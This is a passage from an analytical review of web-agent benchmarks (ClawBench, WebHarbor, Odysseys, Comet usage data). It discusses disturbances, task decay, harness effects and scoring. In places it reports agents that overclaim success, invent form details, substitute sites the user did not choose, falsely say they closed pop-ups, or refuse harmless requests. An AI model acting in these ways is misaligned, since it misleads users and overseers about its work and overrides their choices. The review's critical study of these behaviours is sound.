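| Messy layout | Elements are shifted, rotated or resized | 45.8% | 0.93 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 0.90 |
| Changed clicks, with a notice | Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% | 0.79 |
| Changed clicks, no notice | Some buttons need a double click | 26.2% | 0.73 |

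Pop-ups lowered the models' scores by 11 points, or about a fifth. People passed every checkpoint in every version, though they needed 9.7 steps with pop-ups, up from 7 on the clean sites.

The models' ranking changed little under the milder disturbances but more when the sites changed how clicks worked. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place on the clean sites to seventh when buttons required a double click without warning, but o4-mini, the best model on the clean sites, stayed in the top three throughout. Rankings from clean sites therefore seem more reliable than the scores themselves, at least when the disturbances are moderate.

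The largest drops come from the least realistic change, which requires a double click on ordinary buttons. Few public websites do this, so the results are more useful as a test of whether an agent notices that its usual method has stopped working. The agents often didn't notice, and under the changed rules they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

Bai, Wang and colleagues applied each disturbance separately, but a real site may combine several. If messy code, messy layout, failed actions and pop-ups each cut the score by the same proportion as they did alone, all four together would lower it from 54.3% to about 28%. That figure is only an illustration, because one problem can worsen or hide another. The researchers leave combinations to future work, and their disturbances are simplified versions of what happens on the web.

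WebForge, the benchmark on machine-generated sites, includes pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays from the start. This probably makes its scores more realistic than scores from sites without them. But Yuan and colleagues don't report results for the same tasks with these features removed, so their effect on the scores is unknown.

### How live tests wear out

Testing on live sites doesn't require adding artificial problems, but the tasks go out of date. Xue and colleagues found that 47% of sampled Mind2Web tasks had become invalid or outdated after about two years. At a steady rate, about 27% of the remaining tasks would be lost each year. Yuan and colleagues cite another study in which a smaller share, 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks, expired within a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Xue and colleagues also counted tasks that were still possible but no longer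 matched the recorded path.

Even the lower rate would distort comparisons over time. An agent that completes 80% of a set of tasks would score about 70% a year later if 12% of the tasks had become impossible and the grader counted them as failures. Its developer might conclude that a software update had made it worse. Testers can remove the impossible tasks, but then the old and new scores come from different sets of tasks. Online-Mind2Web replaces them with tasks of similar difficulty, which keeps the benchmark usable but still changes its contents.

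Blocked access can be a bigger problem than outdated tasks. In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, while 22% of WebVoyager tasks were outdated. Xue and colleagues had left out sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web, so many of these blocks probably arose later or depended on where and how the agents ran. *TimeWarp* predicts that websites will become more restrictive toward automated visitors.

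Whether to count a blocked attempt as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. It is a failure for someone who wants a hotel booked, but it doesn't help a researcher compare two models. *WebHarbor* excludes blocked attempts from its live scores as invalid, so those scores only measure how agents perform on sites that let them in.

### Do gains carry over?

Developers can test directly whether scores carry over by training an agent in one setting and checking whether its score rises in another. *WebHarbor* compares two agents that started from the same small, 4-billion-parameter model. One practiced 2,102 tasks on 704 live websites, and the other practiced 2,288 tasks on 123 copied sites. The table gives their success rates before and after practice.

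| Agent | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena (copies) | WebHarbor test (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| After practice on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% | 19.7% |
| After practice on copies | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Training on copied sites raised scores on both live tests, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, by more than 20 points. The WebVoyager result is more convincing because the training included no copies of that benchmark's 15 sites. The training did include copies of most Online-Mind2Web sites, though not the benchmark's tasks, so familiarity with the sites' layouts may have contributed to that gain.

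Practice on live sites also raised both live scores, but the agent got worse on both sets of copies, probably because the copies test different kinds of tasks. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that gave valid results for all three agents, 128 only required finding information. In WebHarbor, about a third of the tasks require logging in, and a similar share change something on the site. An agent can apparently get better at finding information and worse at other tasks, and the established live tests would show only the improvement.

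Oddly, the agent that practiced on copies gained only 0.9 points on WebHarbor's own test, or about three tasks out of 306, when the test's checking program scored it. An AI judge that graded the same attempts put the gain at 6 points. *WebHarbor* trained only one model this way, and its live-test figures for the other two agents come from an earlier study. The experiment is good evidence that practice on copies can help on live sites, but it doesn't show how large the benefit usually is.

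Two other studies also suggest that practice on copied or artificial sites helps agents elsewhere. For *Fara-1.5* (2026), researchers trained one agent on copies of four WebVoyager sites (Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub and Hugging Face) and another on other material, then tested both on the real sites. They concluded that copies can be a useful substitute when developers can't practice a task on the open web, even though the real sites had ads, delays and different layouts. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), practice on artificial websites improved a small agent's results on three outside benchmarks, with the largest gains on the two that most resembled the training sites.

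Whether scores carry over seems to depend more on how similar the tasks are than on whether the sites are real. The small agents that practiced single skills, such as dragging a slider, got better at those skills but worse on three outside benchmarks, because they had learned to stop after one skill. A developer who reports a large gain on one benchmark has shown only that the agent is better at that kind of task. To show broader improvement, the developer needs a second benchmark with different tasks that nobody used while improving the agent.

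### The case for control and the case against

Two agents that visit a live shop an hour apart may find different prices or stock, and only one may get a CAPTCHA. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that a tester therefore can't blame the model for a failure based on the final result alone. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how well online shops serve agents, makes the related point that failures on live sites reflect both the agent's limits and the site's restrictions.

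Zhu and colleagues liken a controlled test to a wind tunnel. Engineers can compare two wings fairly because the air flows over both in the same way, but the result doesn't guarantee how either wing will behave in untested conditions. They also warn that a fair comparison of models requires keeping both the website and the harness fixed. On WebHarbor's copied sites, GPT-4.1 completed 26.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 26.9% in one harness. In another harness, with the same sites and tasks, they completed 1.0% and 79.7%.

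The opposing argument is that a perfectly repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Caban applies the psychological concept of criterion validity, which is how well a test's scores correlate with a result outside the test. For a web agent, that result would be success in real use. Running the test in a controlled environment doesn't by itself establish this correlation. Caban also cites a review of 10 well-known agent benchmarks, 7 of which had flawed tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks.

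Caban argues that such weaknesses multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of what the test is meant to measure, the simulation 80% and the grading 75%, then at most

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

of it remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and the three percentages are invented for the example. The evidence on simulation also concerns simulated customers who talk to an agent, where success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on the model that played the customer. It doesn't directly apply to copied websites. The argument is still a useful warning against checking only one part of a test. A faithful copy of a shop can't make up for a faulty answer key.

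The two sides partly want different things from a test. A researcher who wants to know which of two models is better, or why one fails, has good reason to use copies. In the two comparisons where the harness probably stayed the same, the ranking on copies matched the ranking on live sites. But every agent that did reasonably well on copies scored 4 to 19 points lower on live sites, so a score from copies is better read as an optimistic estimate of live performance.

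These comparisons involve three and four agents, too few to settle the question. Yuan and colleagues say a formal study of correlations between benchmarks was beyond their scope. As informal support, they note that their ranking resembles one on a set of 100 hard browsing tasks, where Gemini 3 Pro came first, Claude 4.5 Sonnet second and GPT-5 third. But they tested GPT-5.2, not GPT-5, so only two of the three models are the same.

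A larger study would also have to allow for errors in each ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares published agent rankings with statistical estimates of the models' underlying ability, which adjust for the conditions in which each model ran, such as an unusually good harness. Across nine sets of results, the typical rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. When rankings match ability this loosely, two tests may disagree because of ranking errors rather than differences between copied and live sites. To tell these causes apart, testers would need to run many agents several times on both versions of the same tasks, with the same harness and grader, and record whether each live failure came from the agent, a block or a change to the site.

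## What happens when an agent must complete a transaction on a live site?

A test order on a live shop is a real order, so most live benchmarks stick to finding information. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nearly the whole purchase by letting agents work on the real website until a program blocks the message that would place the order. In April 2026, the best of eight models completed 33.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, although OpenAI reports a score of 92.8% for it on Online-Mind2Web. Part of that gap reflects what the agents couldn't do, and the rest comes from agents that quit early, websites that kept them out, and the test itself.

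### Blocking the order at the last moment

The benchmark has 153 write tasks on 144 live platforms, including shopping, travel, pet care and job applications. Zhang and colleagues asked people which websites they regularly used and what they might want done there. They then dropped tasks that only required finding information, needed a paid subscription, or depended on a phone code or an identity check. They also dropped tasks with more than one irreversible step, because the program blocks only the last one.

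A person completed each task while software recorded every action. The researchers used the recording to identify the final request, the message the browser sends to the website's server to place the order or submit the form. When an agent triggers the same request, the program saves its contents and keeps it from reaching the server. In the human runs, the program intercepted every final request and never interfered with ordinary page loading.

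All agents work for the same imaginary customer, Alex Green of Toronto. They receive Alex's personal details, résumé, a working email address and a fake credit card. They have full permission to act and are instructed not to ask for confirmation.

One task in the ClawBench documentation requires the agent to order one pad thai from Uber Eats, delivered to Alex's home, with the note "no peanuts". For tasks like this, which end at a payment page, the blocking program has no request to look for, and the fake card prevents a real order.

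Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges each attempt by comparing it with the human recording, although the agent may take a different route to the same result. An agent passes if the blocked request has the right contents, or if it got as far as the rules allow. Trying to pay with the fake card or reaching a compulsory phone check during sign-up counts as far enough. An agent that can't get past a CAPTCHA fails.

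These rules make the score depend heavily on the judge. The eight models passed 215 of 1,224 attempts, but the program blocked a final request in only 111 attempts. So at least 104 of the passes, nearly half, had no captured request for the judge to check.

Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with human graders on two models. The judge and the graders agreed on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's attempts, and the graders gave it a slightly higher score, so there is no sign that the judge favored its own model. For GPT-5.4, agreement was 85.0%. The judge passed 10 of its attempts, the graders passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. If those figures are right, they agreed only on failures. GPT-5.4's score is low on either count, but it doesn't show which tasks the model can do.

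### The scores in April 2026

The table includes the median number of tool calls per attempt. A tool call is one instruction from the model to the harness, such as a click or a request to see the page.

| Model | Tasks completed | Success rate | Median tool calls | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 33.3% | 61 | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40 | 26.1% | 37 | $1.02 |
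| GLM-5 | 37 | 24.2% | 61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 | 19.0% | 60 | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 18.3% | 63 | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9.8% | 39 | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 6.5% | 4 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5 | 3.3% | 16 | $0.11 |

With 153 tasks, the margin of error on Sonnet 4.6's score is about 7.5 points, so its lead over Qwen 3.5 could be due to chance. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks (44.4%), and at least one model failed each of the other 85. A user who knew the best model for each task could have had those 85 done, or 56%.

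Results varied a lot by type of task. Sonnet 4.6 completed 10 of the 16 shopping tasks. Zhang and colleagues break down results on the eight job-search tasks for six models, which together succeeded once in 48 attempts.

Failed attempts also cost money, so the average cost per completed task is higher than the cost per attempt. Sonnet 4.6 cost about $22.50 per completed task, and GLM-5 about $2.60. A typical attempt by Sonnet 4.6 took ten minutes, while a person typically needed less than four and a half.

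An agent can pass a task without getting the customer anything useful. In one task, the agent had to get car insurance quotes from Insurify, which serves only the US. The site rejected Alex's Toronto postcode, so Qwen 3.5 entered one from New York and worked through about 40 screens to reach the quotes. The judge passed the attempt, and Zhang and colleagues praise the agent's recovery, but the quotes are for a place where Alex doesn't live. The judge also passed an attempt in which Sonnet 4.6 made up a phone number.

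### Does strength on other benchmarks carry over?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong results on established benchmarks don't transfer to everyday transactions. GPT-5.4 scored 86 points lower on ClawBench than on Online-Mind2Web. The ranking of the models is also surprising. Sonnet 4.6 completed five times as many ClawBench tasks as GPT-5.4, although the two were about equal on Odysseys. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 3 Flash, which cost half as much to run.

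GPT-5.4's low score is weak evidence of its skill at checkout, though, because in at least half of its attempts it apparently never loaded a page. It averaged only 13 tool calls per attempt, and the median number of requests its browser sent to any website was zero. Its ten successes therefore came from at most 76 attempts, a success rate that is still poor but at least twice the published one.

The harness was probably part of the problem. All eight models ran in one called OpenClaw, and the ClawBench team has since run several models on the same 153 tasks in another, called Hermes:

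| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Not tested | 24.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Not tested | 17.6% |

GPT-5.4 completed nearly four times as many tasks in the Hermes harness, and Sonnet 4.6 gained 24 points. Some websites may have changed between the runs, but the change of harness is the most likely reason for gains this large. The widely quoted 33.3% is therefore a poor measure even of what Sonnet 4.6 could do in spring 2026.

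The results still support the weaker claim that a high score for finding information on live sites doesn't imply a similar score for transactions. Even in Hermes, GPT-5.4 scored 67 points lower than it did on Online-Mind2Web. The cause of this gap is unclear because the tasks, harness, grader and access to the sites all differ, much as they did in WebChoreArena's smaller live-site test.

### Unable, unwilling or shut out

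An agent can fail to place an order because it can't operate the website, because it declines to finish, or because the website blocks it. A developer would respond differently to each, but a success rate counts them all as failures. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues read the records of 26 of Sonnet 4.6's 102 failures. They counted 29 causes, because some attempts had more than one.

| What went wrong | Attempts | Likely kind of failure |
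|---|---|---|
| A bot check stopped the agent | 8 | Denied access |
| The attempt ended before the final submission | 7 | Unclear |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Denied access or inability |
| It chose the wrong version of a product | 4 | Inability |
| It got caught in a loop on a changing page | 3 | Inability |
| It made up details for the form | 2 | Inability |

If these 26 failures are typical, bot checks caused about 31 of the 102 failures. Without those tasks, Sonnet 4.6 would have completed 51 of 122, or 42%. Excluding the login failures too would raise that to about 50%. The sample is small, so these figures could easily be off by ten points. Still, access problems alone probably don't explain the low score.

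Inability is easiest to see when several models attempt the same task. One task was to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle with four possible times for a one-hour meeting. All three models understood the request, but only Qwen 3.5 completed it. It switched the calendar to month view, picked the four dates and finished in under five minutes. GPT-5.4 couldn't get the calendar to accept a time and gave up, offering to use a different scheduling site. Gemini 3 Flash sent the harness an invalid command, got an error, and repeated nearly the same command more than 100 times until it ran out of time. Sonnet 4.6 also tended to make more tool calls when it failed, with a median of 120 compared with 64 when it succeeded.

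There is less evidence on how often agents refuse tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless requests because of their safety rules, but they don't count the refusals. The closest figure is the 85 of 153 attempts that GPT-5.4 ended itself. It could have refused far fewer, because an agent can also end an attempt when it is stuck, as GPT-5.4 was on Doodle, or when there is a technical fault. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131 attempts and GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit in 69, but neither pattern suggests that the model objected to the task.

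Zhang and colleagues also found that, for six of the eight models, many failed attempts reached the last confirmation page but never submitted the order. Their main example is a purchase from Soko Glam, a cosmetics shop. Sonnet 4.6 put a cleanser and a serum in the bag, went to the checkout and filled in the name and email address, but the attempt ended while it was typing the street address.

The test itself probably cut the agent off in the middle of a word. The shop's page had automatically sent a draft of the order, with the address still blank, and the blocking program treated the draft as the final request. According to the ClawBench documentation, the program shuts the agent down as soon as it detects that request. The judge then failed the agent for not submitting the order. If this happened on other sites, the test caused some of the apparent hesitation there too.

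A second example raises doubts about the "wrong product" failures. The request was for a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets from DoorDash, and Sonnet 4.6 put exactly those in the cart. The judge objected to the McNuggets, apparently because the person who made the recording had ordered two boxes of ten. The agent had chosen the right food, though it still deserved to fail because it never completed the checkout.

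Some users would also welcome an agent that stops at the final button. Someone spending $400 on a flight may want to check the dates before paying. ClawBench tells agents not to ask, so it scores an agent that pauses for approval the same as one that can't find the checkout.

### Newer models and newer tasks

ClawBench now has a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms, graded differently. A program first checks whether the agent sent the expected kind of final request. DeepSeek V4 Pro then judges whether the contents of that request match the user's instructions. It grades every attempt twice, once under a lenient rule that passes the attempt if nothing contradicts the instructions, and once under a strict rule that counts anything ambiguous as a failure. The table shows the four leading models, all run in the Hermes harness.

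| Model | Sent the expected request | Passed, lenient rule | Passed, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

Opus 4.7 sent the expected request in 71 attempts, but only 32 of them passed under the strict rule. The other 39 may include mistakes, correct orders whose details the judge couldn't confirm, and drafts like the one from Soko Glam. The choice of rule alone changes Opus 4.7's score by 20 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place under either rule.

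GPT-5.5 reached the final request about as often as GLM-5.1, so GPT-5.4's tendency to stop early isn't a fixed trait of OpenAI's models. Harness problems persist, however. GLM-5.1 completed 45 of the new tasks in the Hermes harness but none in OpenClaw, where its predecessor, GLM-5, had completed 37 of the old tasks. A technical fault seems a likelier explanation than a complete loss of ability.

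These scores can't be compared with April's 33.3% because the tasks and grading both differ. The published tables also leave out the newer models that lead other benchmarks, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably do better.

*AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a more recent test that covers more products in less depth. Decodo, a technology vendor, rated 45 agents on ten functions, including filling in forms and completing purchases. Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act shared the top score of 18 out of 20. Decodo relied partly on the products' documentation, so a high score is better evidence that a product offers these functions than that they work reliably.

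### Reading and writing on 452 sites

ClawBench contains only write tasks, so it can't show whether agents do worse at writing than at reading under the same conditions. Skyvern's *Web Bench* (2025) has both kinds, with 5,750 tasks on 452 of the world's 1,000 most visited websites. Skyvern, which sells a web agent, built the benchmark with Halluminate. Each agent could take up to 50 steps, and people checked every result, at a cost of about $3,000 per agent.

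The agents did about as well on read tasks as their WebVoyager scores would suggest, but every agent did much worse on write tasks. They often reported success when they hadn't finished, or failed to find the right element, such as the button that closes a pop-up. Some clicked "Submit" and treated the task as done, although a CAPTCHA had appeared and the form hadn't gone through.

Write tasks include logging in, entering security codes and downloading files, as well as filling in forms. Websites guard these actions more closely than their public pages, so the lower scores reflect restricted access as well as a lack of skill. Skyvern separates agent failures, such as poor navigation and running out of steps, from infrastructure failures, such as blocked websites, unsolved CAPTCHAs and rejected logins. It concludes that the browser service an agent runs on matters as much as the agent.

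Skyvern has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells the kind of browser service that it calls equally important, and most of the competing models ran on that service during the test. Its own agent came first on write tasks, which it describes as the area with the most room for improvement. Anthropic's agent came first on read tasks and overall, so the results don't all favor Skyvern. The gap between reading and writing is more credible than the ranking because every agent showed it. The agents all date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

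### Bot checks, logins and legal objections

The purpose of a bot check is to tell people from programs, and a web agent is a program. If the check works as intended, it stops a perfect agent just as surely as a clumsy one. An agent's chance of completing a task is therefore

P(success) = P(access) × P(success | access),

where the last term is its success rate on sites that let it in. An agent that completes 90% of tasks once inside, but gets into only 70% of the sites its user needs, completes 63% overall. A better model raises the second factor and may do nothing for the first.

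Many benchmarks, including WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, mainly measure the second factor because their makers left out protected sites. This makes the tests easier to run and fairer to the models, but removes some of the sites people most need. Skyvern's examples of failures include an agent that couldn't open the website of Chase, a large US bank.

Zhang and colleagues examined 40 of the tasks that the models failed. Bot checks stopped agents on Instacart, Zillow, Indeed and several other sites. Other sites, including Asana and Crunchyroll, stopped them at the last step by requiring a security code, a confirmed email address or a payment method on file. The researchers don't say how many tasks each obstacle affected.

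Some blocked agents then made a different mistake by switching to another site. GLM-5 had to apply for a one-bedroom apartment in Toronto through Zillow, but a bot check kept it out. It correctly identified the problem, then went to another rental site and typed in a search, but never applied for anything. Other agents replaced Uber Eats with DoorDash. A user might prefer that the agent just report that it couldn't access the site, especially if it would otherwise send an order or a job application to a company the user didn't choose.

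Logins are less of a barrier because the user can help. Every ClawBench attempt starts with an empty browser, so the agent often has to create an account first. A real customer may already be logged in, and can read out a code sent to their phone. ClawBench scores therefore probably understate how often agents would succeed for such customers. But ClawBench also passes an agent that reaches a phone check, which overstates success when the customer isn't there to enter the code, because the customer would then have no account and no order.

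A site's owner can also go to court to keep agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon argued that the agent accessed its store without permission and was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. They disagree over whether an agent needs the site owner's permission as well as the customer's.

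If a court requires the owner's permission, a developer without it has to keep its agent off the site. The agent's success rate there immediately drops to zero, even though the model and its benchmark scores haven't changed. An agreement between the developer and the owner could restore access just as quickly. Owners' rules also limit what researchers can test. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who runs ClawBench to respect websites' policies and avoid heavy automated traffic, and they say the benchmark isn't meant for getting around access controls or terms of service.

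## What do people use web agents for, and how would a score translate to that use?

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) is the first large field study of what people ask web agents to do. It covers the use of Perplexity's Comet browser between July 9 and October 22, 2025. People mostly wanted help with documents, accounts, email, coursework and research, and they rarely asked the agent to buy anything. Five of the six authors work at Perplexity, and the sixth is at Harvard. They measured how people used the agent and left its performance to future work. Turning a benchmark score into an estimate for real use would require both this kind of data on requests and evidence on outcomes, which is much scarcer.

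### What Comet users asked for

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 people who had used the agent and used software to classify all of those people's agentic queries. They define a query as agentic if the agent takes control of the browser or acts in another application, such as a calendar, through a direct software connection. A question that needs only a web search doesn't count. They left out business customers, private browsing and the rare queries that triggered more than one such action.

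| Topic | Share of queries | Common requests |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and workflow | 36.2% | Edit a document, change account settings |
| Learning and research | 20.8% | Help with course exercises, summarize research |
| Media and entertainment | 15.8% | Search social media, play an online game |
| Shopping | 10.0% | Search for products and summarize them |
| Jobs and careers | 7.1% | Complete a job application, search profiles |
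| Travel and leisure | 6.7% | Search for flights or lodging |
| Other | 3.4% | – |

The first two topics make up 57% of queries. The shares are approximate because the software's topic labels matched the reference labels on only 89% of 1,000 test queries.

Users ask the agent to search far more often than to buy or book. In the flights and transportation category, 93% of queries involved searching and fewer than 10% involved booking. Purchases of services and bookings of travel, lodging and restaurants make up about 0.7% of all queries. Purchases of goods don't appear in the published breakdown, so they make up less than 0.5%. In total, at most about 1% of queries asked the agent to buy or book something.

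Other writing tasks included creating or editing documents (6.6% of queries), managing settings or profiles (4.3%) and completing job applications (2.3%). Users can usually undo a bad edit to a document, but not a submitted job application.

### How the mix compares with benchmark tasks

Google's document tools, email services and LinkedIn account for a third of the Comet queries. People normally log in to all three, but WebVoyager excludes sites that require a login, and Jang and colleagues removed login-dependent tasks from Odysseys. Most Online-Mind2Web tasks only require finding information. The best-known live benchmarks therefore leave out much of what Comet users did most.

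Self-hosted copies of websites can cover some of this use. REAL has an imitation of Gmail, and WorkArena tests office work, though only in ServiceNow. Coursework is harder to find in benchmarks. Helping with exercises was the most common single task on Comet, at 9.4% of queries, but WebArena's shop, forum, code-hosting site and store back office offer few chances to test it. Travel accounts for two of WebVoyager's 15 sites but only 6.7% of Comet's queries.

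The Comet mix shouldn't become the new standard either. People who had access before the general release in October were a third of users but made two-thirds of the agentic queries. Perplexity also promoted Comet on campuses at the start of the fall semester, which may have inflated the share of coursework. The data don't show how many steps each request took, so there is no way to sort the queries into difficulty tiers.

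What people ask agents to do also depends on what has worked before. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of blind people using agents in desktop programs, some participants avoided tasks involving banking or passwords, and some stopped trying a type of task after repeated failures. Trouble with formatting in Microsoft Word led some to avoid similar editing in OneNote. If Comet's users behaved the same way, their queries underrepresent the tasks the agent did badly. An agent's success rate in real use could even rise because people had given up on the requests it kept failing.

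Newer figures are mostly user counts. The Information reports that ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, peaked at 4 million weekly users among paying subscribers and fell below 1 million within months. A person with knowledge of the product said people didn't quite know what to do with it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites problems with speed, reliability and security. Neither report gives a completion rate, so we can't tell how many users left because the agent failed to complete their tasks.

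By July 2026, OpenAI estimated that its Codex and ChatGPT Work products had about 10 million weekly users combined, according to The Next Web (2026). Codex is mainly a programming tool, so the figure is weak evidence about browsing. People may still rarely hand a whole task to an agent. Of 35 participants in *Task-State Governance* (2026), 31 used ChatGPT, but only one reported delegating a multi-step task for an agent to complete alone.

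### What users' votes measure

Asking the person who wrote the request is one way to get evidence on outcomes. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) paid people to submit tasks that required interacting with websites. Two models, picked at random from five, attempted each task in the Browser Use harness. The person then compared the two results and voted for one or declared a tie. The final data contain 109 votes from 98 people.

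To rank the models, Anupam and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, in which a user prefers model i to model j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))),

where θ is a model's strength. Only the difference between two strengths matters. Adding the same number to every θ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the votes can rank models but can't show whether the winner completed 90% of the tasks or 10%. A vote that both results were bad would have helped with that, but Anupam and colleagues ignored such votes because they wanted to compare partial progress.

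DeepSeek R1 ranked first, although it was the only model that couldn't see screenshots. In a follow-up test, it consistently misled users by saying it had closed pop-up banners that it couldn't identify. Its reports may have won it some votes. The ranking is also uncertain because each pair of models received only 11 votes on average.

People tended to agree on which attempt was better. When new viewers judged a sample of the same pairs, their majority matched the original vote 63% of the time, and 100% of the time when ties were excluded. They spent an average of 57 seconds on each pair, probably too little time to check many answers against the websites. Anupam and colleagues discarded about half of the 213 responses they had first approved, partly because of system outages.

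### Watching people use an agent

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people who were new to agents. Each person spent up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks with Operator or Manus, another commercial agent. The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

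Participants generally managed the tasks, but Shome and colleagues had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and doable. Even so, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a bot check. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people didn't realize anything had gone wrong. One participant noticed that Manus had made up courses.

Which agent people preferred depended on the job. On a usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and Manus 78.0. For slides, Manus averaged 90.6 and Operator 69.8. If someone did both jobs equally often, Manus's average would be 5 points higher. If holiday planning made up more than about two-thirds of the work, Operator's would be higher. These ratings come from only 10 to 13 people each and measure ease of use rather than success, but success rates can be weighted by task mix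 in the same way.

### Recalculating a score for a different mix

If w_k is the share of a user's requests in difficulty tier k, and s_k is the agent's success rate in that tier, the expected overall success rate is

S = Σ w_k s_k.

On Odysseys with 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect rate of 44.5% overall and 11% on the 109 hard tasks, so it must have completed 77 of the other 91 tasks, or about 85%.

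Now assume that only a fifth of a user's requests are that hard. At the same rates, the agent would complete

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.70,

or 70% of the requests. Assume also that websites block a fifth of all attempts at random. The expected rate falls to 0.8 × 0.70, or 56%. Both shares are invented for the example, because the Comet data include neither difficulty nor blocked attempts.

| Assumption | Expected success |
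|---|---|
| Odysseys mix (54.5% hard) | 44.5% |
| One-fifth hard | 70% |
| One-fifth hard, one-fifth blocked at random | 56% |
| One-fifth hard, and only easier requests blocked | 53% |
| One-fifth hard, and only hard requests blocked | 68% |

In the last two rows, sites still block a fifth of all attempts. Blocking reduces success least when it affects requests the agent would probably have failed anyway. The example also counts some blocks twice, since Odysseys already marks a requirement as failed if a CAPTCHA stops the agent from meeting it.

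The recalculation assumes that success within a tier stays the same outside the benchmark. A user's easier requests might involve a password or a confusing intranet, neither of which Odysseys tests. Reweighting corrects for the test's having too many hard tasks, but it can't show how well an agent would do on kinds of tasks the test leaves out.

A different mix of tasks can also change which agent is best. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of model and agent software on 77 everyday requests, such as recommending a backpack under $75. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the highest overall pass rate, 54.55%. But GPT-5.6 Sol did best at looking things up, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied for first on customized documents and tools. The agents ran in command-line programs such as Claude Code, so the results are better evidence about web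 research than about operating a browser. With so few tasks of each type, some of these leads are probably due to chance.

### Time, cost and checking

Two agents can have the same success rate but take very different amounts of time. In *FP-Agent* (2026), every agent tested completed all the tasks on a set of artificial pages, typically within three minutes, but Skyvern took up to ten minutes on the flight-booking form. Some participants in the study by Shome and colleagues thought the agent was far slower than searching by hand.

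Slowness matters less if the user can do something else in the meantime. The user still has to describe the task and check the result. Suppose a task takes m minutes by hand, d minutes to describe and v minutes to check, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the user notices every failure and then does the task by hand, the user's expected time is

d + v + (1 − p)m.

If the user does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, delegating saves time on average only when pm is greater than d + v, where p is the agent's success rate, m is the time the task takes by hand, d is the time to describe it, and v is the time to check the result. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time, and the user needs two minutes to write the request and four to check the result. Delegating a 20-minute task then takes the user 12 minutes on average, which saves 8. Delegating a 5-minute task takes 7.5 minutes,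 which loses 2.5. Even an agent that always succeeded would lose the user a minute on the 5-minute task, because describing and checking it takes six.

Failed attempts also raise the cost of each completed task, as they did on ClawBench. A subscriber may not see this cost but still loses time on the failures.

Users don't notice every failure, though. If the agent fails 30% of the time and the user misses a quarter of the failures, 7.5% of all requests end with an uncaught error, and nearly one in ten of the results the user accepts is wrong. A benchmark can't measure this figure, because its grader checks for errors more systematically than a busy user would.

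Researchers can separately measure how well people check an agent's answers. *HANSEL* (2026) gave participants eight tasks with an agent's response to each, and up to five minutes per task to submit the correct answer. It recorded their time, answers, confidence and effort. Adding such a test to a benchmark would show whether an agent's mistakes are easy to spot. An agent that fails slightly more often but shows clearly where each answer came from could be more useful than one whose polished summaries make errors hard to spot.

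### Unwanted actions on real websites

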